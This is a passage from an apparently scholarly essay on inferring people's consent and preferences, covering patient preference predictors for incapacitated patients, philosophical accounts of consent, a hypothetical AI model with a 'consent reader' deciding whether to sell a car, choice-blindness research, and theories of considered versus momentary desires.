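| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The kappa statistic corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce. In the first row, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that their patient would want it. At those rates, surrogates who knew nothing about their particular patient would still be right 95.1% of the time. The actual surrogates were right 96% of the time, which is only about a fifth of the way from 95.1% to 100%, so kappa was 0.18. The surrogates therefore knew what people usually want after a stroke, but mostly failed to notice when their own relative wanted something else.

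People may not realise how often they misjudge their partners' wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss people over 50 believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were right, but more than 80% felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. More confident people did tend to guess somewhat better. Still, people who feel sure of the answer have little reason to raise an unpleasant subject.

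### A predictor built from other people's answers

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a computer could supply that knowledge. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios described recovery only as "unlikely", so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was negative in this way.

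The rule was correct in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than the 68% in the review, probably because the usable scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about individual patients. In one of the surveys it was based on, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, and the rule is wrong about everyone who would.

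A better predictor would distinguish between groups of people. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Large surveys would ask people which treatments they would want in various situations, and about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences. A statistical model would learn how their treatment preferences correlate with these characteristics. For an unconscious patient, it would estimate the probability that somebody with her characteristics would want a given treatment.

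Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners at predicting whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The highest accuracy was 70.6%.

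That is less impressive than it sounds, for the same reason as the stroke results. Meier and colleagues used the same Swiss survey, and 63.3% of their respondents wanted resuscitation. Predicting yes for all of them would have been right 63% of the time, so machine learning seems to add roughly seven percentage points, and its lead over the partners mainly reflects how poorly they predict. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected participants differently.

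Anyone training a predictor on hospital records instead of surveys would first have to decide what it should predict. A team of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists ran into this problem when they considered building an assistant for resuscitation decisions, according to a post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog. Records contain the instruction that was in force for each patient, which may differ from what the patient would have wanted. If a hospital's doctors tended to talk frail patients out of resuscitation, a model trained on its records would reproduce the doctors' habits as if they were the patients' wishes.

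### A predictor built from the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) begins with S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might indicate that most young women of her background would not want it to, while her own emails might suggest that she would.

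They therefore propose a personalised predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of texts, in this case by or about one person. These could include medical records, emails, blog posts, purchase records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. The developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. If the patient had left few records, relatives could answer questions about her.

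The model would predict which treatment the patient would want and how she would want the decision made, such as how much say her family should have. Ideally, it would also estimate how certain and how strong those preferences are. Earp and colleagues would at first give its output to surrogates and doctors as one more piece of information, under existing local rules.

Nobody seems to have published a formal test of this design. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they are still working on a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by the Swiss predictor, whose main developers had been among their critics, but it learned from survey answers, not from anything participants had written. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page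 omits the number of participants, how often they would have agreed with a simpler rule, and whether they saw the system's suggestion before answering. That prototype also learns from structured questions about medical scenarios, which are much closer to the decision than old emails.

The digital twins in the previous section raise a more serious doubt. They matched people's survey answers fairly well, but in games for real money they predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. Starke and the ethicist Ralf Jox have warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. If it also wrote in the patient's style, her family could easily mistake those views for hers.

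*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma in its title. If S made her wishes clear in her emails, her family can read the emails and needs no model. If the emails contain nothing relevant, it is hard to see what the model could learn from them. In the cases in between, hints are scattered through thousands of messages that nobody has time to read. Earp and colleagues give an example of such a case, in which a P4 might report that John once wrote to Jack that he would never want to be kept alive like Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John's family could find that email, check the date and ask Jack about it. But a good search tool would have served them just as well as a simulation of John, and would be easier to check.

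### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Some critics would object to even an accurate predictor. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than choosing the treatment she would have chosen. On a strong version of this view, the decision should rest only on reasons that she accepted or would have accepted. S might have wanted the feeding to continue because of her faith. If a machine recommended continuing it because of her age and postcode, the recommendation would match her wish but would not be based on her reason, which the machine cannot appreciate anyway.

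Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to understand the reasons for a patient's wishes. If a grandfather has told his family that he wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wish without knowing why he chose that figure. Many patients cannot explain their own preferences when doctors ask.

The reply is effective against the demand that the machine appreciate reasons, but less so against the worry about where the answer comes from. The grandfather's family are passing on something he said, whereas a predictor that relies on other people's answers is only estimating what he would say. A personalised predictor falls somewhere in between, depending on whether it has found something he said or only a resemblance to people who write as he does.

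*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing two ideas of autonomy. Autonomy as sovereignty means being informed, weighing the options and making a decision, which neither a prediction nor a relative can help an unconscious patient do. Autonomy as authenticity means receiving treatment that fits the patient's own preferences, and a more accurate predictor would serve this better. Consent belongs with sovereignty because it is something a person does. A predictor might therefore make a patient's care fit her preferences better without bringing it any closer to care she has consented to.

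### Evidence about other people

A related objection is that statistics about a group are the wrong sort of evidence about one person. Suppose that 90 of the 100 people in a stadium climbed the fence without paying. Few people would fine a given spectator on that basis alone, even though he probably deserves it, because the evidence would be the same if he had bought a ticket. In an example from Shalowitz and colleagues, a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and a predictor calculates that 90% of men like him would refuse antibiotics. He might object to having his treatment decided by what similar men would want.

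If we ignore the statistic, the man in the stadium goes free, which is the right default because he is presumed innocent. There is no such default for the man with pneumonia, because either giving or withholding antibiotics could go against his wishes. Someone must choose, and a doctor who refuses to look at the statistics will usually rely on general impressions of what old men want, which are also statistical but less reliable.

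Personal data would answer part of this objection. An email that John wrote because he dreaded ending up like Jack's father is evidence of his own view, since he would not have written it if he had felt otherwise. But not all personal data is evidence of this kind. John's shopping history would probably be the same whether or not he wanted treatment, and a model could use it only by comparing him with other people who buy the same things.

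### Patients who would refuse the tool

The philosopher Jakob Mainz has raised a different objection, that people can have preferences about how others find out their preferences. A woman might want treatment to stop and still hate the idea that an algorithm worked this out from her social media posts. Doctors who relied on the algorithm would go against one of her wishes even if they made the treatment choice she wanted.

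Earp and colleagues answer that the tool should be voluntary. People could refuse it in advance or exclude particular material, such as old posts that no longer reflect who they are. This covers patients who have thought about the question, but most have not, since the tool is useful because people tend not to leave instructions. For patients who haven't considered it, Earp and colleagues list four options without choosing between them: ask a relative for permission, use only public information, go ahead anyway, or don't use the tool.

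They also suggest that the model itself might infer whether the patient would object. That seems circular, because the model would have to go through the patient's emails to find out that she would not have wanted it to go through them.

Evidence about what people want can help in choosing a default. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. The surrogates commonly thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use a predictor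 to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. A patient who wants her family to follow the predictor and a family that wants the final say could therefore disagree about how to decide, even before they consider a particular treatment.

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin points to a simpler approach, giving people strong incentives to write advance directives, which are instructions for a time when they can't decide. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that even a long directive will not cover every situation, but a predictor could help to write one. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a P4 could fill in a draft while the person is still well enough to correct it. This may be the best use of the technology, because once a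 person has corrected and signed the draft, her doctors can follow her decision instead of a prediction.

### The hurricane

A similar argument, with lower stakes than the one about unconscious patients, concerns Katya, who can save her absent neighbour's porch from a hurricane only by entering his property. Gerver (2020), in *Inferring Consent Without Communication*, argues that consent requires common knowledge. Katya must know that the neighbour permits her to come in, and he must know that she knows. Some philosophers conclude that he has to tell her, but Gerver thinks that facts about the world can sometimes make this unnecessary. The neighbour has heard about the hurricane, Katya knows that people care about their porches, and he knows that she knows this, so each can work out what the other thinks without either saying anything.

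The case has a gap, because Katya can't tell from her inference whether her neighbour has waived his right or only wants to. He may, for example, still be looking for his phone so that he can waive it.

Renzo objects even if Katya has guessed correctly, because she is not responding to any sign of what her neighbour decided. He would still object if inference were more accurate overall, because he thinks people should respect autonomy rather than promote it. On this view, Katya should not override her neighbour's decision, even if a policy of overriding such decisions would produce more outcomes that match what people decided.

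The two methods also make their mistakes about different people. Suppose that, of 1,000 absent owners, 950 have decided to let a neighbour in and 50 have decided not to. Inferring their decisions from what owners want sends a neighbour into every garden and is right 95% of the time. A device that responds to each owner's decision but gives the wrong result 10% of the time is less accurate, and 95 owners lose porches they would have let someone save. But it keeps neighbours out of the gardens of 45 of the 50 who refused, while inference keeps them out of none. People who refuse particularly need the power to refuse, and a method that always predicts the usual answer takes it away from them.

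This shows that higher overall accuracy cannot settle the matter, even for someone who doesn't care about Renzo's distinction between respecting and promoting. It doesn't prove that the device is better, because losing a porch may be much worse than finding a neighbour in the garden, and with 95 porches at stake, some of the 50 might agree.

### When there is no decision to respond to

Suppose the neighbour is asleep on a long flight and has not heard about the hurricane, so he has decided nothing. Renzo preferred signs to inferences because signs respond to what the owner decided, but here there is no decision to respond to. A perfect lamp would stay dark. Katya would learn from it that he had not waived his claim, but not whether he would mind.

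S is in this position permanently, as far as anyone can tell. Unless she thought about artificial feeding before her heart stopped, she made no decision about it for her doctors to track or ignore. If she didn't, Renzo's argument gives them no reason to prefer a less accurate method. Accuracy then matters a great deal, including accuracy about unusual people, since a majority rule would get S's wishes wrong if she were one of them.

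Her past can still make a difference. If she once told her sister that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, she had formed a view, and the remark is a sign of it in Renzo's sense. Her doctors should give it more weight than a percentage that would have been the same whatever she had said. (A later section takes up what to do when earlier instructions conflict with what a patient seems to want now.)

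All this assumes that the person really cannot be asked. A quarter of the visibly unresponsive patients in the six-centre study could follow commands, and some of them might have been able to answer questions. Doctors therefore have reason to try to reach such a patient before consulting a predictor. Because the tests miss so many people, doctors can't be certain after one failed attempt that a patient is unable to answer, and they have reason to try again, at least if the decision can wait.

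### Acting rightly without consent

Katya may be entirely justified in saving her sleeping neighbour's porch, but her justification works differently from consent. It comes from the storm, the value of the porch and her inability to reach him, so it covers only what those reasons require. It doesn't allow her to repaint the porch, even if she correctly predicts that he would love the colour. If he lands early and calls to tell her to stay out, his decision overrides her prediction, even if she was 95% certain of it. She then has to stop unless the loose boards threaten somebody else.

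Responsibility for mistakes also differs. Suppose Katya cracks a paving stone while carrying in the timber. If the neighbour had asked her to come, he would arguably have accepted some risk of that, as Arnold does in Bolinger's case when he consents to surgery. But he was asleep and accepted no such risk. He may well decide to overlook the damage, but Katya still owes him an account of what she did.

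The difference between predicted and actual consent is largest when an act would be hard to justify without consent. A healthy man can agree to give a kidney to a stranger, and his consent is most of what makes the operation permissible, since it harms his body for someone else's benefit. If he were temporarily unconscious and a predictor estimated a 95% chance that he would have agreed, surgeons would still have to wait until he woke up and ask him. A similar prediction about a blood transfusion could reasonably influence whether they gave him one, if he needed it and the decision couldn't wait.

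Ana's case is much closer to the kidney than to the transfusion. Selling her father's car would permanently give up something of hers, and she is awake and the assistant can message her. Even a very accurate prediction that she would accept the offer gives the assistant a good reason to tell her about it.

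## When the reading and the person's word disagree

Suppose the assistant messages Ana about the offer for her father's car. She may refuse even though a consent reader indicates that she is willing, or agree even though it detects strong reluctance. She may also not reply, while the reader indicates that she has decided to sell. In each case, the assistant needs to know how much weight to give her answer or silence relative to the reading.

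When an owner says "I don't want to sell it," she is describing her state of mind, and she could be mistaken or lying. "Don't sell it" is an instruction about her own property, and no evidence could show that it is false because it doesn't describe anything. People use the two sentences almost interchangeably, so they may treat evidence against the description as a reason to ignore the instruction.

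In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, Winokur (2021) distinguishes people's special knowledge of their own minds from the deference others owe them when they say what they are thinking or feeling. Ana's right to refuse a sale doesn't depend on either. Similarly, a pollster may predict a woman's vote better than she can, but officials still count her ballot, not the prediction.

### She says no and the reading indicates yes

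Suppose the reader detects desires and never makes a mistake. Ana refuses the offer, and the reader correctly shows that she would love to be rid of the car. The assistant still has no error to correct, because she may want the money and refuse anyway, perhaps because she wants more time to decide or dislikes the buyer. Better evidence of her desire therefore can't overturn her refusal.

A reader that detects waivers creates a harder conflict. If its light came on a minute before Ana wrote "no", she has probably changed her mind, and her message is the newer evidence. But if the light stays on after she writes, either the reader is wrong or she is permitting the sale in her head while refusing it in words.

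When a person refuses and the reader detects permission, the reader is much more likely to be wrong. Suppose that one in 100 people who refuse an offer for their car has silently decided to permit the sale, and that the reader is right 95% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) Of 10,000 people who refuse, 100 have decided to permit the sale, and the reader detects this in 95 of them. It also wrongly detects permission in 495 of the 9,900 who meant what they said. An assistant that sold whenever the reader detected permission would sell 590 cars, 495 of them against the owner's real decision. The other 95 owners could have had their sale by sending another message.

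A perfect reader would flag only the 100 owners who had secretly decided to permit the sale. On the mental-state view, selling their cars would not violate anyone's consent. Even someone who holds that view has a reason to want assistants to obey the spoken refusal. If a no counted only when the reader confirmed it, Ana could stop a sale only by controlling her thoughts, which few people can do reliably.

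Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, takes a political version of this worry from Isaiah Berlin. Once people believe that someone has a hidden "true" self, those who claim to know it can justify almost anything in its name. Lavazza adds that they could do the same in the name of the "right neuronal activation", and calls this paternalism at its fullest. An assistant that sold the car to satisfy Ana's "real" wish would be doing this on a small scale, by explaining away her refusal as a symptom.

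The reading may still be useful after a refusal. Perhaps Ana wants to sell but refused because she thinks the offer is a fraud, and the assistant has already checked the buyer's payment. It can tell her about the check and let her answer again. It should not keep asking until her answer matches the reading, because that would wear her down into agreeing.

### She says yes and the reading indicates reluctance

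Suppose Ana writes "yes, accept it" and the reader picks up strong reluctance. People often agree to things they dread. In one of Renzo's cases, the estranged son's attempt to take the money leads to an accident that injures his parent's hand. The parent must decide whether to let the son amputate a finger to save the hand. The parent doesn't want to lose a finger, and the son's behaviour created the choice, but the parent's consent is still valid. It would be invalid if the son had created the choice in order to control what the parent decided.

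So Ana's reluctance doesn't cancel her yes, because she has used her authority to permit the sale. But her yes is also evidence that she has understood the offer and is deciding freely, and reluctance can weaken that evidence. She may simply be sad about her father, which doesn't affect her consent. But the signal could look the same if she had missed the line about breaking the car up for parts, or if a relative were threatening her.

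The assistant can tell them apart by asking a question, where a more sensitive scanner might not. It could write, "The buyer will break the car up for parts. Shall I still accept?" That seems better than "You seem reluctant", because Ana would then have to defend a feeling, and the remark might change it, as discussed below. If she says yes again, the assistant should normally accept the offer. Otherwise people who hesitate over everything would have to confirm each decision several times, while decisive people would answer only once.

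The detected reluctance also affects who is to blame if the yes turns out to be invalid. According to *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero*, Guerrero holds that a person who justifiably believes that someone endorses an act is not culpable for going ahead, even if the belief is false and the act is wrong. An assistant without a consent reader would have this defence if it received a clear yes. Once an assistant detects something that looks like fear, its belief may no longer be justified, and ignoring the signal doesn't restore the defence. Anyone who installs a consent reader therefore becomes responsible for following up what it detects.

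Guerrero also suggests that endorsement comes in degrees. If a person only "kind of" endorses something, it is unclear whether she kind of consents or whether her endorsement has to reach a threshold. A spoken yes deals with much of this problem in practice. Ana may be only slightly more for the sale than against it, but by saying yes she decides that this is enough. A reader that reported her endorsement as 60% could not make that decision for her.

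### A yes that is meant to deceive

Sometimes a reading contradicts a yes because the speaker is lying. A car owner might tell a man he can take her car while privately withholding permission, because she dislikes him and wants to report him for theft. If consent is only a mental act, she has not consented, and he seems to wrong her by driving away.

Renzo, drawing on work by Ferzan, argues that a borrower does not wrong a car's owner by taking the car if she deliberately led him to believe that he may. By misleading him, she forfeits her claim that he leave it alone. Otherwise people could turn others into wrongdoers just by lying about their own minds, and the others would have no fair chance to avoid it. The same applies if the owner gave permission and then silently withdrew it while encouraging the borrower to believe that it still held. Renzo thinks some people who mislead others unintentionally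 may also forfeit their claims.

Forfeiture differs from consent because the owner loses her claim through how she treated the other person, whatever she decided. So what she says can affect her claim even under a theory that places consent entirely in the mind.

A consent reader would weaken the argument for forfeiture. If the borrower can see that a reliable light is off, the owner's lie has not deceived him, and he has a fair chance to avoid wronging her by asking again. People who buy such a reader could therefore rely on a spoken yes less than other people can, which is awkward for its sellers.

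The argument also seems to need an exception for people who pretend because they are afraid. A woman who says yes because a third person has threatened her deliberately misleads the listener, but it would be cruel to conclude that she has lost her claim. Fairness to the listener requires only that nobody blame him if he could not have known.

Renzo uses the same concern for the other person to explain why people can't withdraw consent from something that has already happened. If they could, someone who had carefully asked for permission might become a wrongdoer a week later. Some philosophers defend retroactive consent, and Renzo says that accepting it would be compatible with the rest of the theory. So if Ana agrees to let the assistant sell her car and regrets the sale the next day, her regret doesn't make the sale a violation of her consent, though it may still be a reason to ask the buyer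 whether he would cancel.

### She says nothing and the reading indicates yes

If Ana doesn't answer, the assistant has no statement to compare with the reading, and her silence is only weak evidence. It means almost nothing if she hasn't seen the message. If she opened it half an hour ago and went back to her meeting, it suggests that she has refused or put off deciding. Whether a silent decision could release the assistant from its duty depends on the theories of consent discussed earlier, but even if it could, the assistant would need enough evidence that she had made that decision.

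How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. The summary of Guerrero's paper describes Jack and Jill, who both want to know whether a house is empty. Each asks the neighbours, knocks and looks inside, then does it all again a week later, and finds no sign of an occupant. Jack is counting the town's residents, while Jill will demolish the house if nobody lives there. Jack has probably done enough to know that it is empty. Many people would want Jill to do more, although her evidence is the same.

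Guerrero offers two explanations and thinks at least one must be right. High stakes may raise the amount of evidence a person needs before a belief is justified. Or the belief may be equally justified in both cases, but acting on it is wrong when too much depends on it. The second explanation is easier to apply to software, because an assistant could keep one estimate of what Ana has decided, use it freely to sort her messages, and require much more before using it to sell her property.

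Guerrero uses this reasoning to defend "affirmative consent", the standard that sexual partners should have a clear positive sign before they go on. He sees it mainly as a rule about evidence. The stakes in sexual consent are high, so people need strong evidence before they believe they have it or act as if they do.

A reading would fall into Guerrero's category of perceptual or observational evidence, which he lists beside direct testimony from the person and indirect testimony. Any of these can turn out to be misleading. He also describes several obstacles to knowing whether somebody consents, and they would trouble a consent reader as well:

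- Endorsement can be vivid and emotional in one person and barely noticeable in another, so there may be no common pattern to look for.
- People often have no view about the details, such as who should get the car.
- Attitudes can change until the act is over, which makes a reading from ten minutes ago a record of the past.
- People may endorse something implicitly, without having it in mind, and a device that detects current thoughts could miss this.

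Direct testimony can include conditions, which are especially relevant to the car. Ana can answer "yes, but not before Sunday" or "yes, if he lets me keep the radio". A light that is either on or off can't show a condition, and even a decoder that produced sentences could find one only if Ana had already thought of it, whereas asking her might make her think of one.

### People who explain choices they never made

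This reasoning relies heavily on what people say about themselves, and psychologists have shown that such statements can be badly wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences they thought they saw. They knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why.

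People can also lose track of which option they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had participants choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later studies that reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed in 33% to 50% of cases.

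Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people compare AI answers. Developers use such comparisons to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of answers online, selected the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants detected 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

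Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Afterwards, 40% showed some form of awareness, and nine people who had not reported a single swap could describe the trick. Some explanations also fitted the participant's original answer better than the one on the page. Swaps were harder to detect because people couldn't compare the two answers again on the page. Participants also had little reason to care about either answer, whereas Ana cares about her father's car. The higher detection rates for moral and political views suggest that people are harder to fool about things that matter to them.

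Better questions may also help people to report their choices correctly. A reader's comment under IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* describes a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues, in which a trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing before showing them the swapped card. According to the comment, they then detected 80% of the swaps. A comment is a weak source for a number, but the idea is plausible, because someone who has just recalled looking at a face has more to compare with the card in front of her.

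The choice blindness experiments give a reason to trust a person's earlier choice over her later explanation of it. The researchers could tell that participants were wrong only because they had a record of what the participants had openly chosen. The experiments provide no evidence that a brain scan would have shown what a participant wanted more accurately than the choice itself, so they don't justify ranking a scan above a person's word.

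They do give a reason to be careful with records. If the assistant wrongly summarises Ana's message as "Ana agreed to sell" and shows her the summary, she might accept it and even explain why she agreed. If she doesn't object, that doesn't confirm the summary either, because nine of Wu's participants reported no swaps at the time but could describe them later. The assistant should show Ana her own words instead.

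### Readings that change the mind

A false report of someone's choice can alter what she prefers afterwards. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped faces influenced participants' later choices, and secretly reversed political answers shifted how they intended to vote. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes a similar result for a moral survey, where switching people's answers lastingly changed their attitudes. On its interpretation, when people report on themselves, they both recall what they think and update their picture of who they are, which can influence what they think next.

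A displayed reading could work in the same way. Suppose Ana is undecided about selling her car, and the assistant writes, "You seem ready to sell the car." She wonders why it might think so, and remembers the repair bill and how little she drives. By the time she answers an hour later, she is ready to sell, so the statement has become true, though it was false when she read it.

Her yes could still be valid consent, because people often change their minds after a remark from somebody else. But it would no longer be independent evidence that the reading was correct. If the developers measured the device's accuracy by what owners later did, they would count decisions it had influenced as correct readings. Suppose 30 of 100 undecided owners would sell if left alone. If a useless device tells all 100 that they want to sell, and this persuades 15 more, the device will seem to be right about 45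 of them.

Researchers could test for this by randomly dividing owners into three groups. They would tell one group that a reader had found them ready to sell, tell another that it had found them unwilling, and tell the third nothing. Because the messages would be unrelated to the owners' real states of mind, any later difference between the groups would come from the messages. The researchers would have to use minor possessions and reveal the deception before anyone lost something they valued.

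The choice-blindness experiments give some reason to expect an effect, but not a good estimate of its size. Wu's participants saw an ordinary web page that supposedly repeated a choice they had just made, so they could have checked it against their memory. If a machine reported a wish Ana had barely formed, she would have much less to check the report against. On the other hand, she might distrust the machine, and she has had years to grow attached to the car.

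### Who has the last word about a mind

Displayed readings could also weaken people's authority over their own minds more generally. *Brainreading of perceptual experiences* sets out the traditional view that if you report experiencing a pink elephant, nobody is entitled to deny that you are having that experience, even if there is no elephant in the room. Brain imaging might change this, because a scientist could come to know what you are seeing as well as you do, or better.

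A machine can take over this authority without being more accurate than the person, as long as people treat it as if it were. In the undergraduate thesis *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Power to Define Mental States*, Kao (2026) points out that when a device labels someone "distracted", the label reflects its engineers' assumptions. Kao worries that such labels will replace people's own judgement and change how they understand themselves. If Ana's family or her bank accepted the reading whenever she disagreed with it, she would lose much of her authority even if the readings were usually wrong.

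Using these devices to correct people is also a problem because researchers often judge the devices' accuracy by what people say. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, cites a study in which language models estimated personality traits from old Facebook posts. On average, the estimates correlated at only 0.29 with people's descriptions of themselves. The models did poorly if the self-descriptions are the standard, but if the self-descriptions are unreliable, the figure doesn't show how well the models did. A device trained on many sincere statements might still detect an occasional lie, but it could not reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes about themselves, because it would have learned the same mistake.

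Even a correct reading may come before the person has made up their mind. In *Promises but Also Perils* (2026), Lavazza warns that others could mistake tentative thoughts for settled convictions, and that people who know they are being observed may start to think differently. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, discuss the similar concern that people may deliberate less freely if they can't do it in private. Ana might avoid even imagining a sale if she knew the assistant could mistake the thought for a decision.

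People can still see readings of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) includes readouts of brain activity among the ways people can learn about their own minds. Ana might be glad to know that she tenses up whenever someone mentions the car, and she could treat this as she would the same remark from a friend. But the assistant should ask for her decision before offering her the reading, so that it has at least one answer the reading did not influence. If she then looks at the reading and changes her answer, the assistant should follow the new one, without counting the change as proof that the reader was right.

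## A momentary wish and a considered preference

When Ana opened the repair bill for her father's car this morning, she wanted to sell the car. In spring she had said she would keep it. An accurate mind-reader could have detected each wish on the day she had it, so better scanning can't settle which one the assistant should act on. The assistant needs a view about which of a person's conflicting wishes represents her. Philosophers have proposed three main candidates: the wish she endorses when she thinks about her own desires, the one she would have if she were better informed, and the one she committed herself to earlier.

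### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) compares two drug addicts with the same craving. Both want to take the drug and also want to refrain. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire for a particular desire to lead to action. When the craving wins anyway, this addict can sensibly complain that he took the drug against his will, although he also wanted it. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire wins.

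A second-order volition requires more than wanting to have a desire. A therapist who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. A machine that detected his wish for the craving and supplied the drug would be giving him something he did not want.

On Frankfurt's view, Ana's irritation does not represent her if she notices it and wants it to have no influence on what happens to the car. But people often have passing moods without forming any attitude to them. If Ana has formed no attitude to her irritation, there is no second-order volition for a mind-reading AI to find.

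Watson objects that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Ana might wish she were less sentimental about the car, but also dislike the hardness in herself that makes her wish it. If a desire needs backing from a higher one, the higher one seems to need backing too. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He replied that someone can commit himself decisively to a desire, such as an unreserved desire to concentrate on his work, and that no question about still higher desires then arises. Watson thinks this reply is either arbitrary or implies that the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire.

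Watson proposes looking at what people value. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good life. On this view, some wishes have more authority than others because they come from her judgement about what is worth doing. But values can be hard to tell from habits. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about considering it, though he sees no reason to stay married. Ana's reluctance to sell could be like that. Watson also concedes that neither theory copes well with people whose values come from indoctrination.

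### What an informed person would want

A person can endorse a wish wholeheartedly and still be wrong about the facts. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions that lead philosophers to look at informed wishes instead. The first is that what is good for someone should have some connection to what moves her. The second is that what moves her is a better guide to what is good for her when she knows the facts.

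*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a procedure that Richard Brandt proposed and called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that could affect his desires, including accepted science and publicly supported facts, and nobody tells him what he ought to want. For Brandt, whatever the person would still desire afterwards is rational for him to desire.

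In Peter Railton's version, as quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), an ordinary individual, A, acquires complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and becomes A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. This extra step matters because A+ may not need what A needs. An Ana who knew everything would already know what was wrong with the car, so she would have no use for a mechanic's inspection, but she would want the ordinary Ana to get one. Murphy (1999) also notes that Railton requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts.

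The vividness requirement causes problems even in simple cases. In an example from *On the limits of idealized values*, Denny knows a $10,000 donation would probably save several lives, but is inclined to spend the money on a grand piano. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives meant, he would donate. Most people will approve of that result. But he could also spend an afternoon vividly imagining the piano, and the theory needs a reason to give that less weight.

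Connie Rosati (1995) makes a more general objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Some choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, affect what a person will value afterwards, so to compare those lives she would have to take the standpoints of the different people she might become. According to Beaulieu's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati concludes that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority for us. An Ana who knew what it was like to be a nun, a racing driver and a scrap dealer might be a very strange person, and it isn't obvious why the real Ana should take her advice.

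Beaulieu replies to part of this objection by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among the motives the theory starts from. A less ambitious reply may be enough for a decision about a car. Ana needs to know only what the repairs cost, what the buyer plans to do with the car, and perhaps how she felt after giving away her father's other things. Knowing this would not turn her into somebody else, though someone must still decide which facts to include.

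### The same facts in a different order

Even with a fixed list of facts, the result may depend on the order in which Ana considers them. Suppose she has no leaning at first, and the family photographs count one point for keeping the car while the repair bill counts one point for selling it. People tend to discount whatever goes against the view they have begun to form, so suppose also that whichever item she considers second counts only half.

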